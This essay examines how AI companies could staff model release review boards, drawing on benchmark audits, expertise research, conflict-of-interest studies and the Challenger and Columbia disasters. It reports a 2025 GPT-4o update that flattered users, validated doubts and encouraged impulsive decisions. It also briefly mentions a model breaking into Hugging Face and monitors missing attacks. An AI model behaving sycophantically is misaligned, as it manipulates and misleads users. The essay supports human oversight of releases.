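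Engineers with hands-on experience had missed the flaws earlier. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an older benchmark, and three expert engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, but dozens of bad ones survived. The engineers who found them in 2026 had the advantage of a short list of problems that a strong model kept failing. This suggests that experienced reviewers do better when they have suspicious results to examine than when they are given a general instruction to check quality.

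A second audit gives a rough comparison between experienced people and an automated check. In February, OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated filter first picked out 286 suspect tasks from 731. AI agents then investigated them and a researcher made the final judgement, which marked 200 as broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, marked 249 as broken.

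The gap was widest for tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, against 4.1 per cent for the agents. The engineers may have seen problems that the agents missed, or been too strict. There was no independent answer key, so the audit can't show which. OpenAI says that results of this kind inform its deployment and safety decisions, so either error could reach a release board.

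### When intuition deserves trust

Someone with hands-on experience may feel that a result is wrong before they can explain why. Whether a board should act on that feeling depends on how the person formed it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied people such as fire commanders whose intuitions were often excellent. But in their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they reported that they agreed on most of the issues that mattered.

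Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that what the expert can observe is reliably linked to what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those links through prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

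Fire commanders meet both conditions, because burning buildings usually give signs before they collapse and a commander sees many fires. Nurses in newborn intensive care units could detect dangerous infections before blood tests confirmed them, although at first they couldn't say how. Political experts making long-range forecasts do not meet the conditions. They did no better than untrained newspaper readers in a study by Philip Tetlock that Kahneman and Klein cite.

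Evaluators are in a fairly similar situation to the fire commander. An engineer can change the instructions to a model, rerun the test, read the transcript and learn within hours whether the model failed because the task was hard or because a tool was broken. Someone trying to get past a model's refusals finds out almost at once whether an attack has worked. When people who have done this hundreds of times sense that a score looks wrong, it deserves investigation. Their experience must be recent, though, because new models fail and cheat in new ways.

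Judging the chance of a catastrophe is much more like long-range political forecasting. No released model has killed thousands of people, so no reviewer has been able to learn which warning signs come before such an event. A board with a clean record may have had only easy cases, and it never sees what would have happened if it had approved the releases it refused.

Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments in which feedback is misleading. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease to the people he had picked out, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

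Many of a board's questions lie between these extremes. Members may have to judge how soon users will get around a safeguard, how many attacks a monitor will miss, or whether staff will respond to an alert in time. They can learn the answers from incidents and exercises within weeks or months. OpenAI made this kind of mistake when it underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, and people who make such estimates can learn from it.

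One reviewer can therefore be expert in part of a release decision and a beginner in the rest. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it normal among professionals. Auditors may be good at checking money owed to a company but much worse at detecting fraud. An engineer who is good at spotting broken tests may be no better than anyone else at estimating the probability of an engineered pandemic, and she and her colleagues may not notice where her skill ends.

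Her confidence does not reliably show where that boundary is. People tend to feel sure when their information is consistent, even if its quality is poor, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can strongly convince them. A safety case could have this effect on a board if five of its claims depended on the same test.

Some fields have replaced human judgement with mechanical rules, such as formulas. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between the two, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63 and worse in 8, with no difference in the other 65. But such rules need a body of similar past cases, an outcome that can be measured reliably, and conditions that stay much the same, and decisions about catastrophic AI risk have none of these.

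The premortem, which both men recommend, would suit a board better. Members imagine that the plan has gone ahead and ended in disaster, and each takes two minutes to write down why. A facilitator then collects everyone's reasons, starting with the leader's. Assuming failure makes it easier to voice objections in an organisation that has already committed itself. The exercise also draws on what experienced members know about how systems break, without asking them for a probability they have no way of knowing.

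### Understanding the work without doing it

Few people have run advanced AI evaluations, and most of them work for the companies whose models need review. Boards would be easier to staff if members could learn enough by talking to these people. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) and *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish people with "contributory expertise", who can do the work of a field, from people with "interactional expertise", who can't do the work but can discuss it competently with those who do.

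Collins's best example was himself, since he had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves without becoming one. In an experiment reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist wrote answers to the same questions about the field, and nine other physicists in the field tried to tell which was the physicist. Seven couldn't decide and two chose Collins.

This is encouraging for boards, whose work is also mostly reading, asking questions and judging the replies. A member with interactional expertise could follow the dispute over METR's three figures and press the evaluators on their choice. Such members are also easier to find outside the companies, because they don't need to have trained a model. Reviewers of scientific papers and grants already often judge methods they have not used themselves.

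But Collins needed years of close contact to reach that level, and directors who attend a few briefings a year will not reach it. They may learn enough vocabulary to feel that they understand the evidence but miss what a practitioner would find odd about it.

A reviewer who relies on conversation also learns only what practitioners know and choose to mention. If a fluent director had asked in 2025 whether the tests in SWE-bench Verified were sound, OpenAI's staff could have truthfully replied that three experts had checked every problem. Finding the flaws required someone to open the failed attempts, read the tests and recognise that correct code was failing. That takes contributory expertise in software, but not experience working on the model under review.

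A director who lacks even interactional expertise still has some means of judging. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He identifies five kinds of evidence:

- **The experts' arguments.** A layperson may be unable to check the technical premises but can often see whether one expert answers the other's objections.
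- **The views of other experts.** Agreement counts for less when the additional experts have simply adopted somebody else's opinion.
- **Appraisals of the experts**, including academic credentials and professional standing.
- **Interests and biases** that might explain why an expert holds a view.
- **Track records.** A layperson can't follow the calculations behind the prediction of an eclipse but can look up on the day.

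Track records may be the most useful of these to a board, at least for modest claims. If the staff predict a model's test results before running the tests, a director who knows nothing about evaluation can still see how often they are right. No such record exists for predictions of catastrophe. The opinions of additional experts are also weaker evidence if the experts all trained at the same few companies, because their errors are then likely to be correlated.

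For Goldman's method to work, the layperson also needs two experts who disagree openly, and a board may not have them. A board that hears only from the team presenting the release has no disagreement to judge, and the team's argument will usually sound complete. A director without technical knowledge could help considerably by insisting that someone competent argue the other side.

Reviewers can detect some failures without technical skill, as Helen Toner did when she asked for the GPT-4 approval records and found that some were missing. Interactional expertise is probably enough for members who mainly test arguments, follow up on missing documents and weigh the residual risk, but the board as a whole also needs somebody who has recently done the work to look at the raw results and tell members what the summary left out. Otherwise, the board will learn of a flaw only if the presenting staff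 have found it and decide to mention it.

### What code review shows

The best direct measurements come from software companies, where developers routinely check one another's code before adding it to a product. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015) examined about 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects, including Office and Bing.

The researchers first asked seven developers to rate comments on their own code. Developers valued comments that identified faults or led to better code. They found little value in praise or in questions that only helped the reviewer understand the code. The researchers then trained a program to recognise useful comments, using these ratings and 844 comments that they had classified themselves. The strongest predictor was whether the author had later changed the code within a line of the comment. In tests, 89 per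 cent of the comments that the program labelled useful were useful, and it found 85 per cent of all the useful ones.

Depending on the project, 32 to 37 per cent of comments from reviewers who were new to a file were useful, compared with 65 to 71 per cent from people who had reviewed the file before. The share of useful comments rose until about the fifth review, then levelled off at 70 to 80 per cent.

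Having written some of the code made less difference. Reviewers who had changed a file at least once made a larger share of useful comments than those who had not, but the gain ranged from 1 percentage point in the Exchange project to 11 in Bing. Reviewers who had changed a file ten times did no better than those who had changed it once. Bosu and colleagues suspect that the effect looks small because many teams have new developers review code before changing it, so most people who had changed a file had already reviewed it.

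If release review works the same way, members need some direct familiarity with the systems they review but not a long career building them, and they could gain much of the benefit within a handful of reviews. Reviewers from outside the author's team made slightly more useful comments in all five projects, although the difference was too small to matter in practice.

The Microsoft study has two weaknesses as a guide to release boards. It measures the share of comments that were useful but doesn't count the faults that every reviewer missed, which lead to false approvals. It also classes most questions as useless because the author of the code gained nothing from them. Newcomers ask more questions, so this definition accounts for part of their low score. But on a release board, a basic question that the presenting team can't answer may be the most valuable contribution of the meeting.

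Later work also failed to confirm the main result. Turzo and Bosu (Bosu also led the Microsoft study) found no significant association between a review's usefulness and the reviewer's experience writing or reviewing the files in question. Reviewers with more general coding experience did tend to write more useful reviews. Reviews were less useful when the same two people had often reviewed each other's work, and the researchers recommend discouraging such pairings. Together, the two studies give fair support to the idea that reviewers should know the craft, but weaker support to the idea that they should know the particular piece of work.

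### Trained novices at a conference

*A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested whether carefully chosen beginners could help review papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference that had thousands of papers to assess and too few qualified reviewers. At first glance, the results seem to show that experience hardly matters.

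The researchers recruited mostly master's and junior doctoral students from five American universities and asked each to write a trial review of one unpublished paper. They invited the best 52 of the 134 who handed in a review to join the conference. These novices could consult a senior researcher, received examples of good practice and had to correct common mistakes in their first drafts. Mentoring all 52 took about half as much work as one senior reviewer's ordinary duties.

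Senior reviewers then rated the reviews on a scale from 1 to 3, without knowing who had come through the experiment. The novices averaged 2.26, and the main pool of about 3,000 reviewers averaged 2.08. The group that the organisers had picked for experience, past performance or a personal recommendation averaged 2.11. The novices also wrote much longer reviews and revised them more often after reading the authors' replies (in 61 per cent of cases, against 43 per cent).

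Several things besides ability could explain the gap. The novices reviewed 3 papers each on average, while other reviewers had 5.4, and the novices' papers matched their interests and knowledge more closely. Stelmakh and colleagues treat the lighter load as part of the help that novices need, but accept that the better matching could have affected the comparison. They also warn that senior reviewers may have mistaken longer reviews for better ones. At NeurIPS, another large conference held that year, people reviewing for a major conference for the first time also seemed to write somewhat better reviews than veterans, perhaps because they tried harder.

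More importantly for release boards, most of these novices had done research themselves. All 52 were students or recent graduates working in fields related to machine learning, and 77 per cent had publications. Most lacked a record of reviewing and of publishing at the top conferences. The experiment is therefore evidence against choosing reviewers by seniority, but it provides little evidence about reviewers who have never done research.

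The evidence does support choosing reviewers by a sample of their work. The organisers asked candidates to review a paper and kept those who did it well. An AI company could similarly give candidates an old evaluation with a known flaw and see who finds it, which would be more informative than a job title.

The researchers do not think novices could replace experienced reviewers. They suggest that junior people could check technical details such as proofs, while senior people judge a paper's wider importance. On a release board, a junior engineer might likewise be the right person to read failed test runs, even if the company would not want her to decide how much residual risk is acceptable. The novices rated their own expertise lower than other reviewers rated theirs but were just as confident in their reviews, so a board should not rely on novices to say when a question is beyond their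 expertise.

### The sycophancy release

OpenAI has described releasing a model even though experienced testers had sensed a problem with it. On 25 April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and could validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

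OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had produced good results, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so it had to choose between the good results and the testers' vague unease. It relied on the results and later called this a mistake.

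The testers' unease deserved some weight under Kahneman and Klein's conditions. People who spend their days talking to successive versions of a model get plenty of practice and immediate responses, and they are well placed to notice a change in its manner. Like the nurses, the testers could tell that something was wrong before they could say what it was. They complained about the model's tone and style, but nobody explicitly identified sycophancy during the hands-on testing.

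OpenAI responded by giving such judgements more influence. It said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the measured results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to interactive testing and spot checks, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and let some users volunteer to try new versions before launch.

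These changes are sensible, but the case is weak evidence that experienced testers judge releases better than measurements do. People know about the case because the release went wrong. OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, or were content with ones that later caused trouble. If testers had doubts about 10 of 20 updates, for example, and one of the 20 went badly, picking 10 at random would have given them an even chance of including the bad one.

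Hindsight also makes the warning look clearer than it was. After the withdrawal, "slightly off" looks like an early sign of sycophancy, but before the launch it could have meant that a few testers disliked a new style that users enjoyed. Millions of users could also notice the harm within days. That the testers sensed it is weak evidence that they could sense whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, because they have had no comparable practice with that danger.

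## What bias comes with closeness to the work?

Reviewers with hands-on experience often gained it alongside the people whose work the board is judging. They may have built one of the safeguards, stand to gain from the launch, or share their colleagues' ideas about which dangers are realistic. Any of these ties can bias their judgement, and a rule that removes one may leave the others in place.

Bias is easiest to see when board members judge their own work. If the board finds that a monitor misses too many attacks, it also finds that the engineer on the board who built it was wrong.

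A board member who did not help build the model can still have the same deadlines and rewards as the operating team (the people who train, evaluate, secure or ship it). She may own shares in the company, expect a bonus when the model ships, or need the goodwill of an executive who has promised a launch date.

Shared assumptions are harder to notice than conflicts of interest because nobody gains from them. If everyone on a team believes that a model can't hide its reasoning, nobody will order a test for hidden reasoning, and a new member who trained in the same place may not think of one either. In *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, the National Academies made a similar distinction for the outside advisers who help the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judge medical products, treating "intellectual bias" separately from financial conflicts. They gave financial conflicts more attention than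 any other subject.

Closeness can also make a reviewer harsher, because someone who knows a method well knows where it usually fails. So a board can't assume its insiders lean towards approval.

### Why the more accurate reviewer can be the more dangerous one

A simple model separates bias from ordinary error. Let *r* be the true risk of a release. Let *b* be the reviewer's bias, the amount by which her estimates are wrong on average, and let *e* be her noise, which varies from case to case and averages zero. Then:

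estimate = *r* + *b* + *e*

Her error is her bias *b* plus her noise *e*. Its square is *b*² + 2*be* + *e*², and the middle term averages zero because *e* does. Her mean squared error, a common measure of accuracy, is therefore her bias squared plus the variance of her noise (the square of its standard deviation).

In an invented example, an insider underestimates risk by one unit on average, a bias of −1, and her noise has a standard deviation of 1. Her mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. An outsider has no bias but knows less, so his noise has a standard deviation of 2 and his mean squared error is 0 + 4 = 4. If their noise is independent, the average of their estimates has a bias of −0.5 and a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25. Its mean squared error is 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5, which is lower than either reviewer's alone.

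But a board has to decide as well as estimate. Suppose that each reviewer approves a release when the estimate falls below a fixed limit, and that the noise is normally distributed. Take a release whose true risk is 0.5 units above the limit. The insider's estimates average 0.5 units below the limit, so she approves the release about 69 per cent of the time. The outsider approves it 40 per cent of the time and the averaged pair 50 per cent. The insider has half the outsider's mean squared error but is much more likely to approve this release wrongly.

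| True risk of the release | Insider approves | Outsider approves | Averaged pair approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 below the limit | 93% | 60% | 81% |
| 0.5 above the limit | 69% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 above the limit | 16% | 16% | 9% |
| 3 above the limit | 2% | 7% | 1% |

The outsider is better at stopping dangerous releases only when the risk is slightly above the limit. Once the risk is more than 2 units above it, he is more likely than the insider to approve, because his estimates are noisy enough that he sometimes misses even a large danger. He also holds 40 per cent of the releases that are 0.5 units below the limit, while the insider holds 7 per cent. Which of them a board should prefer near the limit depends on how much worse a false approval is than a false hold.

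Averaging halves the insider's bias, but it reduces noise less when reviewers share their errors. A board that knew the insider's bias could do better by adding one unit to all her estimates. Her mean squared error would then fall to 1, and she would pass the release that is 0.5 above the limit only 31 per cent of the time. In practice, nobody has measured the bias of an AI release reviewer.

### Grant reviewers who know more and favour more

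The best attempt to measure knowledge and bias together is *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), a study of the committees of working scientists who score biomedical grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Li found that these reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

To separate the two effects, Li needed to compare applicants of similar merit who had different numbers of influential reviewers from their own area. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), an earlier draft, links almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them. It counts a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Each committee had "permanent" members, who served four-year terms, and "temporary" members, who had similar scientific records but less influence.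 Li then compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Scientists often applied with nearly finished research and published it even if they got no grant. She matched these publications to the applications by the words in their titles and abstracts, and measured quality by later citations. She counted only articles published too soon after the review for the grant money to have affected them.

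In the draft, each additional permanent member who was related to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in the application's quality would. But the link between quality and the committee's decision was more than 50 per cent stronger for applicants with at least one such member. The benefit went mainly to the best applications. In the weakest quarter, an extra related member made no detectable difference, perhaps because the reviewer's fondness for the field and ability to see the flaws offset each other.

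Li estimated that treating related applicants as unrelated would lower the quality of the research a committee funded by 2 to 3 per cent. In the published paper, Li concludes only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding closely linked reviewers at around 3 per cent.

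This is a good reason not to exclude everyone who knows the field from a release review board. It is a weaker reason to let people vote on their own projects, since Li's related reviewers had cited the applicants, not written the applications. If a committee favours a slightly worse grant, the public gets slightly less useful research, but wrongly approving an AI model could be far more harmful than wrongly holding one back. A small gain in the average quality of decisions could therefore do more harm than good if it came with more approvals of models just above the limit. According to Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li similarly warned that in financial regulation the harm from bias might outweigh the benefit of expertise.

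### Experts who are harder on their own field

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in which closeness had the opposite effect. They collected 150 short research proposals on endocrine (hormone) diseases and recruited 142 accomplished researchers from one American medical school to evaluate them. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, giving 2,130 scores. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them, and applicants did not know who the evaluators were.

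The researchers measured the distance between an evaluator and a proposal by comparing the proposal's keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. In their strictest comparison, the most distant evaluators scored a proposal 0.86 points higher than the closest did, or about half a standard deviation of the scores after adjusting for evaluators' generosity and proposals' strength.

Boudreau and colleagues think anyone can see a proposal's promise, but it takes expertise to see why it might fail. They considered whether evaluators were marking down their rivals and found little sign of it. Rivalry should have affected the very closest proposals most, but scores changed steadily with distance from the evaluator's own work.

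A safety case may work in the same way. Its claims are easy to follow, and a reviewer who has built similar safeguards is better able to notice what the tests left out. If the insider in the worked example had a bias of +1 instead of −1, she would pass the release that is 0.5 above the limit only 7 per cent of the time, but she would also hold 69 per cent of releases that are 0.5 below it, which should pass.

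The NIH reviewers knew whose applications they were judging and discussed them in committee, while Boudreau's evaluators worked alone and didn't see applicants' names. Plausibly, technical knowledge makes experts stricter and acquaintance or a stake in the field makes them more lenient, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove this. An AI company could test it cheaply by giving engineers test runs from several unnamed models, including the release candidate, and comparing their comments with those of engineers who know which model is the candidate.

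The experiment also casts doubt on the worked example, because the scores of distant evaluators varied no more than those of close ones. If the same were true of AI reviewers, the outsider's standard deviation would be 1 and his mean squared error would be half the insider's. But all the evaluators were successful medical researchers. An engineer and a lawyer on a release board are much further apart in expertise, and Boudreau and colleagues did not study gaps that large.

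Evaluators also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, which combined topics that earlier research had rarely or never put together. Boudreau and colleagues suspect that experts misjudge new ideas by fitting them into what they already know, although they could not rule out that the novel proposals really were worse. On a release board, the new idea may be a new way for a model to cause harm. If members discount it because it doesn't resemble the attacks they have seen, their experience will make them too lenient about a danger that the existing tests don't cover.

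### Money and votes

AI company employees who own shares in their company resemble the FDA advisers whose votes show the clearest sign of financial bias. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of drug advisory committees at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The FDA recorded members' financial ties to the company seeking the drug's approval (the sponsor) and to its competitors.

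Members with ties only to the sponsor were more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties, with an odds ratio of 1.49. If members without ties voted for the sponsor half the time, members with ties only to the sponsor would do so about 60 per cent of the time. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would raise the same 50 per cent to about 83 per cent. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote detectably differently from members with no ties.

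The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) adds that advisers who owned part of the sponsor but no competitor also tended to vote more favourably. Most AI company employees who own shares are in that position. Outside members with holdings in several AI companies may be more prone to bias than the FDA advisers who had mixed ties, because a lenient standard for one AI company could help the whole industry, while a vote for one drug may hurt the maker of a rival drug.

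These results are associations and may overstate the effect of money. A drug company may invite people to join its advisory board because they already think well of its products, in which case they would have voted for the drug even if they hadn't been paid.

Other researchers have found that conflicts rarely change what a committee decides. The campaign group Public Citizen studied 221 FDA meetings and found only a weak link between some conflicts and votes, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. Removing the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes how Joseph Golek and James Cooper used share prices to see which decisions surprised investors. Committees with conflicted members made up most of the sample but only 42 per cent of the surprising approvals.

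Investors are an imperfect standard, since they may have known about the conflicts and expected them to matter. More importantly, an FDA committee usually has enough members without conflicts to outvote the few who have them. At the median meeting, about 13 per cent of those attending had a reported conflict. On a board of an AI company's senior staff, almost everyone may own shares, which would leave no unconflicted majority to outvote the rest.

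### Independent directors who understood the risks

Bank boards before the 2008 financial crisis show that expertise and formal independence together don't guarantee caution. In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) studied the independent directors of American banks, who come from outside the bank's management. Banks with more financial experts among these directors took more risk in the run-up to the crisis, measured by both their accounts and their share prices. These banks performed slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it.

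In a 2012 version of their paper, Minton and colleagues reported that their results were not explained by powerful chief executives choosing experts who would approve whatever they proposed. In a 2010 draft, they also found that expertise went with larger falls in value during the crisis, and that this link was stronger at larger banks.

The experts may have shared their industry's optimistic assumptions, or they may have understood the risks and judged them worth taking for the shareholders. Minton and colleagues think the extra risk was consistent with maximising shareholder value, given what directors knew at the time. Shareholders kept any profits from the risks, while deposit insurers and taxpayers could bear part of any losses.

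In *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) found a similar pattern at 200 German regional cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009. Banks whose supervisory boards had more financial expertise took more risk without performing better. The researchers suggest that entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident. Neither study shows that expertise caused the risk-taking, because a bank planning to expand into complicated products would have good reason to recruit people who understood them.

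Given these studies, an AI board should settle whose losses its members count. An expert director whose duty is mainly to shareholders may accept more danger to the public when she understands the model better, because the company would bear only part of the harm. A board can reduce this problem by stating in its mandate that harm to outsiders counts in full.

### Challenger and Columbia

The people who knew the space shuttle *Challenger*'s hardware best objected to its launch. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the next morning would be unusually cold. They feared that the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints would respond too slowly in the cold to contain the hot gas. On the coldest earlier launch, when the joints were at about 53°F (12°C), gas had got past some of the seals. The engineers recommended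 waiting until it was at least that warm.

Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who were responsible for the boosters, challenged the evidence. Gas had also leaked past a seal on a much warmer flight, and the engineers could not prove that cold was the cause. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for delay, but a senior manager told the vice-president for engineering to think like a manager. Four executives agreed to recommend launching, and the engineers had no vote. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

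The presidential commission on the Challenger accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position and recommended launch, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. Two of those engineers, Boisjoly and Thompson, could also have suffered if the company lost business, but they did not have to answer to NASA for its contract. Their knowledge of the hardware made them cautious, while the managers' responsibilities gave them a reason to approve the launch. A rule that excluded everyone close to the hardware would have removed the two people making the strongest case for delay.

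The engineers' warning also failed to reach the senior NASA officials who made the final launch decision, and they did not know that Thiokol had first recommended delay. Long before that night, NASA and Thiokol had grown used to damage to the seals because shuttles kept returning safely despite it. As a result, the engineers who objected had to prove that the launch was dangerous, when the managers should have had to show that it was safe.

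In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of another shuttle, *Columbia*, during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but the mission's managers did not pursue them. The damaged shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing another seven people.

The board that investigated the *Columbia* accident found that the shuttle programme controlled its own technical requirements and could waive them, while also being responsible for cost and schedule. It recommended giving control of the requirements and all waivers to an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

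NASA first gave these powers to selected engineers who answered to the agency's chief engineer. It later ran the system through its centres' engineering departments, with parallel authorities for safety and health. This change kept the authority close to people who knew the hardware, but also moved it closer to the programmes it was meant to check.

In June 2006, NASA was preparing the second shuttle flight after the accident. Its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching until engineers had redesigned some foam on the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight returned safely, though one safe flight can't show whether the risk was acceptable.

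Under the new arrangement, the technical experts' objection reached the head of the agency, who could still overrule it but had to do so openly. In 1986, a similar objection had stopped two levels below the people who made the decision.

### What would help an AI board

Recusal directly addresses the problem of members judging their own work, and medical committees show that it can be limited to particular votes. For the *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2017 edited by the Japan Esophageal Society*, committee members did not vote on recommendations that relied on papers they had written. The *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients With Lower Extremity Peripheral Artery Disease* lists the sections on which each member with relevant ties could not vote, so those members could still take part in the rest.

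An AI board could do the same with its findings on separate tests and safeguards. The engineer who built the monitor would answer questions about it and leave before the board decided whether it was good enough. She could still vote on whether the biology tests were sound. But the final recommendation depends on every safeguard, so a member who built an important one should not vote on that recommendation.

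Broad recusal can do more harm than good, as when Christiano withdrew from all model evaluations in his government post. If every head of a technical team stood aside, a small company might have nobody left who could read the raw results. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes how the FDA, which has long faced this problem, grants a waiver when its need for an adviser outweighs the conflict. An AI company could allow similar exceptions, provided the board recorded the reason and sent it to the directors before the vote.

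Disclosure of equity would at least let others judge how much a member stands to gain. According to the same work on guidelines, two American research agencies used a threshold of $10,000 in annual income or 5 per cent of a company. A percentage is a poor measure for AI staff, because someone could own a tiny fraction of a very valuable company and have nearly all her wealth in it. The board should know roughly how large the holding is compared with the member's other savings and pay.

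Disclosure only works if members are asked about the right ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 FDA drug meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 per cent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that drug companies helped to fund. At about 11 per cent, the sponsor of the drug under review was one of the funders. Members often did not disclose these ties at the meetings, and the section of the FDA's form that covers them, "Other Involvements", makes up about 2 per cent of the form. An AI company that appoints outside members should therefore ask them about grants to their universities and non-profits as well as the shares they own.

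A board member who fully discloses her shares in the company still has a financial incentive to favour release. Suppose she owns $3 million in shares and expects a delay to reduce the company's value by 2 per cent. A vote to delay release could cost her $60,000. Her shares would also fall if the model caused a disaster, which gives her some reason for caution, but she could lose no more than the $3 million, however many people the model harmed.

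Not tying board members' pay to launches would remove one part of this incentive fairly easily. A launch bonus rewards approval directly and carries no penalty if the model later causes harm. Someone outside the operating team should also set board members' pay and decide their promotions, for the same reason that the *Columbia* board wanted headquarters to fund its technical authority. Shares are harder to deal with, because forcing engineers to sell them could drive away the people with the most recent experience. A more practical rule would require some voting members to have no financial interest in the company, as Anthropic already does for its trustees.

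No study in these fields measured what happened to decisions after an organisation changed its reviewers' pay. The FDA votes make it reasonable to expect some benefit, but they don't show how large it would be.

Written dissent addresses the failure at Thiokol, where the engineers' objections did not reach the final decision-makers. Any member who disagreed would write down her reason and the evidence that would change her mind. The executive and the directors would receive this statement unedited, along with the board's recommendation. Staff who gave evidence should have the same right, since Thiokol's engineers had no vote. Members might soften their objections if they expected them to appear in a lawsuit or a newspaper, so the company would need to protect people who wrote frankly. OpenAI already documents the reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, so requiring it to pass on individual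 objections would be a small addition.

These rules would do little about shared assumptions. Before the *Challenger* launch, people without bonuses at stake had also come to regard damaged seals as normal. They would have had no conflict of interest to declare and no reason to write a dissent.

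## How do the size and mix of a panel change its decisions?

Adding members to a board corrects mistakes only if the members make different ones. The French mathematician Condorcet set out the basic mathematics in his 1785 jury theorem. In the theorem, a group votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same chance of choosing correctly, and their errors are independent, so one member's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. If each member is right more than half the time, the group's chance of error shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

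Suppose each member independently judges 70 per cent of releases correctly and the board decides by majority vote. A board of three is right when all three members are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total of 78 per cent of releases. A board of five is right on 84 per cent and a board of seven on 87 per cent, so each extra pair of members adds less than the pair before.

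The theorem also implies that a majority vote is less accurate than a single member's judgement when each member is wrong more often than right. If each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, a board of seven is right 29 per cent of the time. This could happen to a generally competent board if a new kind of model misled most of its members.

Newcomers can also make a good board worse. Three members who are each right 80 per cent of the time reach 90 per cent by majority vote. If four people who are right 55 per cent of the time join them, the board's accuracy falls to 82 per cent, although all seven are better than a coin toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that, under some later theorems, the best group is limited in size and possibly small. Much of a release decision is complex, and the right answer is hard to demonstrate. *The more the merrier?*,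 a study of groups solving strategic problems, found that large groups might not be preferable for problems of that kind.

### Correlated errors

The most important assumption is independence, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated". They proved a version of the theorem with more defensible assumptions, in which large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong.

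A standard formula shows how much correlated errors can cost. Suppose *n* members estimate the risk of a release, with errors that are equally large on average, and let *r* be the correlation between any two members' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If each error has variance *σ*², the average of the *n* estimates has variance (*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The average of *m* independent estimates has variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent reviewers:

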